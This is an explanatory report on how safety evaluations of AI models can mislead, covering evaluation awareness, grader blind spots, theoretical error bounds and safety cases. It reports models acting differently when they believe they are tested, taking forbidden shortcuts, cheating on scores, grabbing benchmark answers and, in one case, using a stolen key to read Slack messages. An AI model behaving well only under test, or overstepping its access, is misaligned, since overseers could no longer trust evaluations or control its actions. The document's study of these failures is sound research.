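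OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later comparison in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 tasks. The grader flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as severe and 73 of Sol's. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, though the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

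The grader relies partly on reasoning traces, and OpenAI found that Astra's traces reveal less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. So some of the reduction could come from missed cases. If the grader caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, its catch rate for Astra would have to fall to 42% for the two models to have the same rate of severe actions.

An earlier check, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), shows how detection can fail. The grader rated 97.6% of known severe cases as severe, though there were only 21. OpenAI then removed the description of each case's category from the grader's instructions, to simulate a fault nobody had anticipated. The grader still flagged a problem of at least moderate severity in 95% of cases, but it gave fewer than half a severe rating. Human reviewers mostly read the cases rated severe, so many new faults could be flagged without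 anyone looking at them.

### Similar methods at other companies

Anthropic has used a related method for its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview continue transcripts of past Claude Code sessions and found the model less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also recreated a real security incident involving Claude Mythos 5 to test two newer models. Both took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real use.

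*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents with simulated conversations. A batch of 100 takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before customers encountered them. Tools that would change an account return artificial responses, so the test can't show whether a real transaction would succeed. Even if all 100 conversations go well, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate in such simulations, so the bank also evaluates its agents with live customers.

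## Models that behave differently when tested

Evaluators can learn about real use from a benchmark prompt, a red-teamer's message or a simulated conversation only if the model would respond to a real user in the same way. *R*(*Q*) and *R*(*P*) average over different inputs, but both contain the same model, π. An evaluator who assumes that a model fails as often on real fraud requests as on test ones therefore also assumes that it doesn't behave differently when tested.

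A model that recognises tests can break this assumption even if the evaluator has matched the topics, languages and wording of real requests. This is another mismatch between inputs, because something in the input must reveal the test, but it is harder to fix than most. An evaluator who has missed a language can add prompts in that language, but writing more prompts doesn't help if they all still look like tests.

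### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognising a test biases the measured failure rate only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model may be able to recognise a test when asked, but never mention on its own that it might be in one. It may mention this in its reasoning and then behave as usual. Or it may behave differently, whether or not it mentions the test.

If a model takes a share *a* of its inputs to be tests, fails on those with probability *f*₁ and fails on the rest with probability *f*₀, its failure rate is

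$$R = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. If it fails 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 1% of the time when it doesn't, the test will measure a failure rate of 0.11%, but the rate in real use will be 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. If the model fails equally often in both cases, the test will measure the right rate even if the model recognises every test prompt. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude, but allows Claude to point out that a situation looks like a test.

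Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests and its unprompted reasoning about being tested. The model took conventional alignment and ability tests, and separate copies of it then read the transcripts along with real conversations.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test by a copy that was asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says that this is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
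| Reasoning about how the overseers work ("metagaming") | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

The first row measures how well a copy of the model could tell tests from real conversations when it saw the whole transcript and was asked directly. The model doing the task had neither advantage. The copies seem to have relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they misclassified came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The other two rows show that GPT-5.2 raised the subject of testing much less often than it could have, especially outside alignment tests. None of the rows gives *f*₁ or *f*₀.

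Anthropic's measure is more directly tied to behaviour. In its audits, an investigator model reviews each transcript with tools that read the tested model's internal activity, and a judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness has no visible connection to what the model did. According to cheema, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports scores of at least 6 for 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

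Mythos 5.2 could therefore have recognised a test in more than 43% of transcripts, and the 43% doesn't measure how often the test made it behave better. cheema objects that the card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Suppose an audit found failures in 2% of transcripts. The rate without awareness would be 45% if awareness had prevented a failure in every one of the 43%, and zero if awareness had caused all the failures.

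A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of findings from 2026, is mostly about models that behave better in tests, but a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks the consequences aren't real. Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers directly, so its score no longer measured how well it could search.

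### Experiments that change awareness

To measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and compared runs with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

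This is direct evidence that a statement about testing can change behaviour a lot, and that two versions of one model can differ in this respect. But it comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, without changing whether the model thought the task was a test. And 34% is not the rate in real use, because the task was artificial even without the line, and Fable 5.2 may have recognised it as a test in some of those runs. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that had exploitable scoring but wasn't built as a trap, although it hardly ever cheated in most of the environments that were built as traps.

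Researchers with access to a model's internals can change its awareness of being tested without changing the prompt. In a method called steering, they find a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that distinguishes tests from real use, then add or subtract some of it as the model runs. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, also titled *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, applied steering to several openly available models and found that test awareness significantly affected how they handled safety-related tasks, in different ways for different models. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect on one model and use it to correct another's results.

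The reason for the effect is less clear. A model might hide bad behaviour from its testers, or it might try to give them what they seem to want. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to sycophancy and with features related to scheming. Both kinds of steering raised its evaluation awareness by similar amounts. The cause matters more for deciding how to retrain the model than for interpreting a test score, which is equally misleading either way.

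A model's statements about being tested are a poor substitute for such experiments. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* analysed about 32,000 runs of six models and found that cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than whether the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. This is a correlation, and no single added cue had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, an evaluator who discarded only the transcripts that mention a test could easily keep many in which signs of testing had changed the model's behaviour.

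### A lower limit on the error

Srivastava calculates how far wrong an evaluation can be when a model's behaviour depends on a hidden feature of its inputs, called a trigger. A passive evaluator draws inputs at random from the test distribution, sees only the responses and estimates the risk in real use. For any method of estimation, there is a model for which the average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

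Here ε is the chance that a test input contains the trigger, δ is the chance that a real input does, and *m* is the number of test inputs. *L* is the difference between the model's average loss with the trigger and its average loss without it. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *L* is the difference between the two failure rates. For evaluation awareness, the trigger is whatever makes an input look like real use.

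Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 real ones, so δ is 0.1. Suppose also that the evaluator tests 10,000 inputs and *L* is 1. Then δ*L*/4 is 0.025, and the chance that no test input contains the trigger is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. The error is at least 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points.

The proof compares two models that behave identically without the trigger. One never fails, and the other fails whenever the trigger appears, so their failure rates in real use are 0% and 10%. In 90.5% of tests the trigger doesn't appear, so the two models produce the same results and the evaluator has to give both the same estimate. Because the true rates are 10 points apart, any shared estimate is wrong by an average of at least 5 points. Across all tests, the average error for the two models is therefore at least 0.905 × 5, or about 4.5 points. That is twice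 the published limit, because one step in Srivastava's proof is looser than it needs to be. Even an error of a few points matters here, because the evaluator can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails on a tenth of real inputs.

More testing lowers the limit as long as ε is above zero. With 300,000 inputs, the evaluator has a 95% chance of drawing at least one trigger, and the limit falls to about 0.1 points. If ε is zero, the limit stays at 2.5 points however many inputs the evaluator draws.

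### Adaptive testers and access to internals

A red-teamer can choose each input after seeing earlier responses. Srivastava's limit for such an adaptive evaluator is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which contains ε but not δ. With the numbers above, it is about 2 in a million, so the theorem hardly restricts adaptive testing. The proof places the triggers at random, so no search can do better than guessing, but this also makes them as rare in real use as in the test.

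Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic secret to get a trigger that is common in use but that evaluators can't find. Someone who holds the secret can produce inputs that set off the bad behaviour, while no evaluator without it could find one with a feasible amount of computing. This assumption fits deliberate sabotage better than a habit a model picked up in training. The theorems don't settle whether a skilled red-teamer would find the trigger in an ordinary model that notices tests.

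The result is more hopeful for evaluators with internal access, who can use a probe, a program that reads the model's activations and reports whether the trigger is present. How many samples are enough depends on the probe's quality, which is 1 for a perfect probe and close to 0 for a useless one. For a probe of quality 0.8, Srivastava's formula gives about 62,000 samples to keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% probability.

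Part of this advantage comes from the samples of real inputs that Srivastava gives only to this evaluator, not from access to the model's internals. An evaluator with real inputs could run the model on them and grade the responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, about 740 graded responses would give the same precision if the grading were perfect. The theorem also assumes the probe's quality is known, and measuring it would require examples where someone already knows whether the trigger is present.

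### Can tests verify that a model is aligned?

A related argument concerns alignment itself, meaning whether a model follows the intended rules in every situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this the alignment verifiability problem. Each hypothesis θ about the model specifies how it would act after any history of interaction *h*, given any cue *z* about whether it is in a test:

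$$\pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid h, z)$$

An evaluation can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model always follows the rules, and another is that it follows them only when a cue in the prompt indicates a test. If every prompt in the evaluation contains that cue, both hypotheses predict the same results. A perfect score then supports them equally, and repeating the evaluation would not distinguish them.

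It makes no difference why the model depends on the cue. It may have learned good behaviour only for test-like prompts, or it may pursue different aims in different settings. Santos-Grueiro points out that these two cases look alike within the evaluation.

Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, to show that models can behave differently when tested. It complied perfectly when the context stated that it was being evaluated, and behaved differently when the context only implied this. Ordinary training on examples was enough to produce this behavior, but the researcher chose the examples for that purpose, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how often it happens by accident.

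### From worst cases to real models

Both arguments rule out an unconditional guarantee based on behaviour alone, but they don't show that any released model behaves differently when tested. Testing a model on a Monday can't rule out that it fails only on Tuesdays, but nobody would delay a release for that reason, because training is unlikely to produce such a model.

Behavior that depends on being tested is easier to explain, because much of training consists of tasks scored by a grader. Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning (training by reward), Mythos 5.1's reasoning mentioned a grader in most long coding tasks, even though the prompts did not. In training tasks related to alignment, the rate was around 5% at the end. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, describes a small training run in which the model said more often that it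 was being evaluated, even though his team had removed all the examples that mentioned evaluation.

Evaluators can also use the theorems to decide what to measure. A model might tell tests from real use as accurately as the copies of GPT-5.2 did, and fail only on inputs it takes for real use. Those copies mistook at most 1.1% of the test transcripts for real use, so a 520-prompt test would contain at most about six such inputs. If the model always failed on them, the test would almost certainly catch it. If it failed on 1% of them, the test would find no failures about 94% of the time. The evaluator would then report an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, when the rate in real use was about 0.95%.

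Some evaluators already treat this problem as a reason to doubt tests, though not to dismiss them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, evaluation awareness was METR's main concern, and METR gave "Uncertain" as its level of agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals.

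### More realistic inputs

If a model can't tell test inputs from real ones, the trigger is equally common in both. With ε and δ both at 10%, even 100 test inputs would almost certainly include the trigger, and Srivastava's limit would be practically zero. The main attraction of deployment simulation is that it reuses real conversations, which makes test inputs harder to tell from real ones.

The similar rates of "test" verdicts on simulated and real conversations are encouraging but don't prove that a model can't distinguish them. The copies of GPT-5.2 judged one transcript at a time and called most transcripts of both kinds real. Asking a model to pick the real one from a pair, as OpenAI did for coding tasks, is a stricter check. Even then, the evaluator has to assume that the model under test is no better than the judge at distinguishing simulated from real.

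Realism is also hardest to achieve in the rare and dangerous situations where evaluators most want it, which past conversations don't contain. Anthropic writes its audit scenarios to cover these situations, and acknowledges that flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to a model that it is being tested. It bases only a few scenarios on real sessions, partly because a transcript that one model produced is unnatural for another. Models can also recognize familiar scenarios as tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo Research and METR in its reasoning and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

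*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing information about specific evaluations and oversight methods from training data. Nobody has yet shown how much this would help. It might stop a model from recognising a particular organisation's scenarios, but the model could still recognise a test by its format.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations can reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it never says so. Anthropic reads them with a natural language autoencoder, a program that describes in words the activations at one point in a text. In one test of Mythos 5.1, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's descriptions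 repeatedly referred to a scored exercise.

In other cases, the readings suggested that the model treated its environment as fake and its situation as a test, but it still took an unauthorised action. Anthropic did not regard any of these patterns as a sign of significant misalignment. The patterns show that a model can behave well or badly while having unspoken awareness of a test, so finding that awareness doesn't reveal which way a test result is biased. They can't show how common either case is, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model.

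Evidence from inside a model depends on reading its activations accurately. A fluent description of an activation may be wrong, and a reading that shows no awareness of being tested may have missed it. Evaluators can check the accuracy of their readings with a positive control, such as a model trained to behave differently in tests. They can't rely on the model's statements instead, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal and stated signs of awareness don't necessarily occur together.

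Steering is more useful because it can estimate *f*₀, the failure rate when the model doesn't recognise a test. The evaluator reduces the model's awareness that it is being tested, repeats the test and compares the failure rates. If the steering worked, a similar rate is evidence that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. A higher rate could mean that the model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test, but strong steering can also damage its performance in general. Steering equally hard in an unrelated direction would show how much of the increase comes from that damage.

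### Monitoring after release

Monitoring examines real use, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that test inputs resemble real ones. It also allows much larger samples. If a monitor that catches half of all failures flags nothing in a random sample of a million conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 in a million, far lower than a benchmark of a few hundred prompts could establish.

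Anthropic's automated monitoring of Fable 5.1 found erratic but fairly harmless behaviour in less than 0.001% of completions. It found no deliberate underperformance on evaluations and no long-term strategic deception. These negative findings are reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect such behaviour.

A developer can also compare real failure rates with its pre-release forecasts. If a model behaves better in tests, its real rates should tend to be higher than forecast. But other errors can produce the same pattern, such as the software difference that Williams and colleagues suspect for calculator hacking. To look for an effect of testing, the developer has to reproduce live conditions closely and see whether a gap remains.

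Monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. A developer can accept that when a chatbot occasionally invents a reference, and correct the model afterwards. But if the failure is helping someone make a biological weapon, even one may be unacceptable, so the developer needs evidence before release. The developer can also limit the damage from anything the tests missed by releasing the model to a small group of users first.

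## How to report coverage and uncertainty

Most people learn about a test result from a sentence in a system card or a news story. Whoever writes that sentence has to turn an observation, such as 520 responses with no flagged failures, into a claim the observation supports.

### From an observation to a claim

The first step is to name the estimand, the exact quantity that the number estimates. Batalis compares asking someone for the capital of Laos with asking them to choose it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but a correct answer to the second is weaker evidence of knowledge. Similarly, a model that can find errors added to a published laboratory protocol may be unable to help a user whose experiment has failed. A developer who tested whether a model can find added errors should report that, rather than claim to have tested "laboratory troubleshooting".

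The writer should next give the number of failures and trials, and say what counts as one trial. "No failures" could mean 0 of 52 or 0 of 5,200, and 520 responses could come from 520 prompts or from ten tries at each of 52. The writer should also give an interval, since many readers won't calculate it themselves, and say whether it is one-sided.

Readers also need to know the inputs and test conditions, including the languages, conversation lengths and model settings. The computer setup can matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the setup can shift coding agents' scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

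A writer who draws conclusions about real use from test results has to state the assumptions that link the two. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations in any safety plan or regulatory effort. Others can then check those assumptions. For example, a developer that assumes people will use a new model as they used the old one can compare conversations with the two models after the new one is released.

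Finally, the writer should list what the evaluators did not test. The list cannot be complete, but it can include known gaps, such as other languages, long conversations or attackers with more time.

### Kaur's claims ladder

Kaur sets out how many independent, failure-free trials each kind of claim requires. The columns in this table are failure rates that might worry the evaluator. The rows about odds compare each of these rates with half that rate.

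| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below a calculated bound, with 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The result halves the odds of the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the worrying rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
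| The result cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the failure rate that would cause concern is 1 in 100, a developer with 520 clean responses can claim a tenfold cut in the odds. Kaur considers that claim stronger than anything in current system cards. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174. Kaur wants the developer to publish that bound instead of reporting only that no harmful outputs appeared.

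A developer can always make the claim in the top row, but it may be of little use. With ten clean responses, for example, the bound is 26%. Developers should therefore report the bound beside the rate that would be worrying, so that readers can compare the two.

Kaur sometimes calls the worrying rate the category's "base rate", which is easy to mistake for the model's own failure rate, which is unknown. The columns show rates the developer hopes to rule out. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 responses would get through 520 prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time.

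The order of the claims also depends on which hypotheses are compared. If the alternative to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is a model that never fails, cutting the odds of that rate tenfold takes 2,302 trials, fewer than the 2,995 in the row above. A developer who uses the ladder therefore has to state both hypotheses.

### The reporting template

Kaur also proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. The main ones are:

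| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The harm, and the threat the test represents | Fraud by a novice and fraud by an organised gang may need different tests |
| The unit of trial, the number of trials and the number of failures | A hundred messages in one red-team campaign are a single trial |
| Responses per prompt, and the correlation between related trials | Similar trials carry less information than independent ones |
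| An upper bound, with and without an adjustment for correlation | A count of zero gives no limit on the failure rate by itself |
| The smallest difference the evaluator planned to detect, and the test's power to detect it | A small test will often find "no significant change" when a model has become worse |
| How much evidence the developer required, and why | Readers who fear a mistake more can apply a stricter standard |
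| How often the procedure succeeds against a faulty model and an acceptable one | An unsuccessful campaign can't be weighed without both rates |
| Results on reworded prompts and new kinds of attack | The model may refuse only familiar wordings |
| Whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test | The developer then needs other evidence, not a larger benchmark |

Kaur asks for the Clopper-Pearson bound computed from the actual counts and a separate bound from a method that models the correlation. The effective sample size shouldn't be used in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials.

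The evaluator has to choose the smallest difference of interest before the test. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and then pick a difference that the test was large enough to detect. For the same reason, Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance.

The template has no fields for the grader's error rates, the model's settings or the effect of being tested on the model's behavior. Measuring how often a campaign succeeds against a control model reveals some of the grader's misses, but only for the kind of fault the control has. A developer should add all three fields, since any of these factors can change a result more than sampling error does.

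### Three model statements

The figures in these examples are invented, apart from the size of the benchmark. After a clean benchmark run, a developer might be tempted to write that "the model refuses harmful requests". A supported statement would be:

> The evaluators sent version 2.1 of the model 520 harmful requests in English, once each, at the settings used in the public product. The grader flagged no responses. In a separate check, it caught 60 of 100 known failures. If the requests are a random sample of similar requests and the trials are independent, the failure rate on such requests is below about 1.4%, with 95% confidence. The requests are public, so the model may have trained on them. The evaluators did not test other languages, disguised requests or long conversations, and the result gives no bound on failures in real use.

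The bound is 1.4% and not 0.57% because it allows for failures the grader missed.

After an unsuccessful red-team campaign, the tempting claim is that "experts could not break the safeguards, so the model is secure". The developer could write instead:

> A team of five spent 200 hours trying to get usable instructions for a nerve agent from version 2.1 through its public interface, and failed. Similar campaigns succeeded in nine of ten trials against a model with a known weakness, and in one of ten against a model judged acceptable. If those rates are exact, the team's failure divides the odds that version 2.1 has a comparable weakness by nine. At the cautious ends of the rates' 95% intervals, it divides the odds by only about 1.2. The team did not retrain version 2.1 or work in languages other than English.

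A reader who saw only the factor of nine would think the evidence was much stronger than ten control trials can show.

A preference win often becomes "users prefer the new model, which is also safer". The votes support only the first half:

> Raters preferred the new model to the old one in 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons, with each rater voting once. The 95% interval for its win rate is 54% to 56%. The raters chose their own prompts and voted for the response they liked better, so their votes do not measure either model's failure rate. Experts separately graded 500 random responses from each model and found three harmful ones from the new model and two from the old. The 95% intervals for the failure rates are 0.1% to 1.7% for the new model and 0.05% to 1.4% for the old, so this sample does not show which model fails less often.

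### How developers' reports measure up

Kaur reviewed nine developer documents, from the GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 reports of 2023 to the Claude 4 system card of May 2025. Only one yes-or-no harm rate in all nine came with exact counts of both failures and trials, apparently the 4 in 328 from Claude 2's card. None of the documents gave the correlations needed to interpret such a count. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover anything published in the past year and a half.

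Critics complained in 2025 that AI companies' reports on dangerous capabilities did not support the companies' conclusions. OpenAI published results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its model o3, which did well on one and matched or beat experts on the rest. It said that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but not which result would have led it to conclude that they already could. That judgement may have been right, but readers couldn't tell how it followed from the scores.

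Companies also got weaker performance from their models than others did. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on some AI research tasks, although METR had got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on the only test of AI research it ran, then recalculated the score as about 0.72 when the model was given several attempts. A developer who leaves out the number of attempts or the tools the model had can therefore make a capability look much weaker than it is.

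Some reports have improved since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives exact counts of severe actions and of the tasks behind them. OpenAI has also published forecasts and the errors it found when it compared them with real use. But cheema finds that confusing wording and incomplete results in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 leave it unclear how common evaluation awareness was.

Outside evaluators have begun to report the limits of their evaluations. In its summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) lists the evidence it used, which was mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of tests over ten business days. It states that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. These details show readers that METR based its view mostly on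 second-hand evidence, which they could not have learned from its conclusion alone.

### What guidance asks for

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety evaluations. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Anthropic wants a safety evaluation to measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. This applies both to requests for something harmful and to innocent but risky questions, such as the right dose of a drug. A developer should report results for the two separately, because refusing harmful requests does not make the answers to innocent questions correct.

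Official guidance now partly overlaps with Kaur's template. For example, NIST advises on error bars, and the international network advises on checking automated graders.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further towards requiring an argument. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report to the EU's AI Office on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must describe how they ran and scored their evaluations and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Five samples help officials understand what a test involved, but are far too few to check a failure rate. Companies must also explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and why they consider the risks acceptable. Finally, they must state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer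 hold, which requires them to say when their linking assumptions would fail.

### Joining results into an argument

No single evaluation can justify a release, so developers combine results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One example is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight numbered claims. Four concern how likely the models are to have hidden abilities or harmful tendencies, and how much harm these might do. Two concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The other two are that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

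Numbering the claims lets readers see which evidence supports which conclusion. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training and Anthropic's alignment tests. The sub-claims use only the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the four kinds of evidence are.

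Anthropic also lists four limitations. The models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and misalignment that appears only in some situations might be harder to find and more harmful. Readers can trace these limitations to the claims they weaken. For instance, if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, its alignment tests are weaker evidence for Claim 3.

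A safety case can fail even if each evaluation in it was sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a disclosure that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A red team might have shown that the classifiers worked very well, but that result would not have applied to chats where they were not running. The safety case needs a separate claim that the safeguards are running wherever they should be.

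Outsiders can test numbered claims one at a time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or falsify its safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert its developers:

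- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
- Evaluators would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

The third claim is universal, so one confirmed attempt would refute it, but no amount of monitoring could prove it. The fourth determines how strongly a lack of evidence against the others supports them. If monitors would catch only one attempt in ten, finding none during internal use is weak evidence that none took place. Evaluators should therefore test detection early, preferably with attempts they have planted themselves.

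Apollo Research began a trial of the idea with OpenAI in November. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining these four areas.

### Evidence with a shared weakness

Multiplying the strength of separate results is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose that an acceptable model always passes a certain kind of test and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. One pass divides the odds that the model is unsafe by ten, but three passes divide them by 1,000 only if the tests are independent.

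Now suppose that half of the unsafe models that pass do so because they recognise tests, and that a model which recognises one test recognises them all. Let *s* be the share of unsafe models that do this, here 5%, and *t* the chance that any other unsafe model passes a given test, here about 5.3%. The probability that an unsafe model passes *n* tests is

$$P(\text{passes all } n \mid \text{unsafe}) = s + (1-s)\,t^{\,n}$$

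For one test this gives 10%, as before. For three it gives 5.01%, so three passes divide the odds by about 20 rather than 1,000. The first pass divides them by 10, the second by 1.9 and the third by 1.05. A reader who began with even odds should still give the model about a 5% chance of being unsafe, rather than 0.1%. However many tests of this kind the model passes, together they can't divide the odds by more than 1/*s*, which is 20.

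Kaur gives a general version of this argument. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, every result depends on that strategy. However many tests are run, their results together can't reveal more about the model's safety than the strategy itself does. A grader that misses the same kind of failure in each test, or red teams with the same training, can have a similar effect.

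A safety case should therefore state how much evidence each result adds to the earlier ones, and which weaknesses the results share. In the example, a fourth test of the same kind would add little. Monitoring real use could be much more informative, because it can catch a model that behaves well only in tests. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Claim 3. The review of training could fail for different reasons from the alignment tests, but experience with earlier models is weaker support if it comes from tests that those models could recognise.

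Kaur has not worked out how to combine limits from different kinds of evidence, such as interpretability findings and human trials, and doubts that the method would work for real safety cases. For now, evaluators have to estimate the overlap by judgement. If they state their estimate, others can at least repeat the calculation with a different figure.

### What evaluations cannot do

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that safety cases often assume that a model which doesn't show a dangerous capability in tests probably can't use it to do harm. Safety cases also often assume that evaluators will be warned by weaker versions of a capability before the dangerous one appears. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations could establish lower limits on capabilities, and could assess misuse if evaluators were better than attackers at finding weaknesses. They also concluded that evaluations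 could not establish upper limits, reliably forecast future models' capabilities or robustly assess the risks from misaligned models acting on their own.

Their best example of a missing upper limit comes from a test of exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded on 5% of one class of flaws. With better tools and instructions, it succeeded on 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. Later statistical methods don't remove this problem. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests can show that a model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, but only for the tools and prompts that the evaluator used. Such a bound, if sound, is still useful when attackers can't do better with other tools and prompts, but the evaluator has to defend that linking assumption.

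Barnett and Thiergart's condition for assessing misuse also remains hard to meet. Even Anvil, Anthropic's automated attacker, seems to have missed many of the strategies people used. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing models without safety training or by retraining them to be dangerous, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage disappears if attackers steal the model's weights.

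Forecasting has improved more than Barnett and Thiergart expected in one respect. Jones and colleagues can often predict how a model will respond to the worst of many unseen queries, and OpenAI can often predict which faults will become more common after a release. But these methods work on a model that already exists, and Barnett and Thiergart were concerned with models that nobody has trained yet. The methods also don't show that warning signs will appear in time.

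Even when warning signs appear, people may disagree about them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold for an early warning. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that companies would face pressure to explain away a triggered warning, and recommended cautious limits that outsiders could verify. The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic gave in to such pressure, but it does show why a threshold needs a precise definition before the test.

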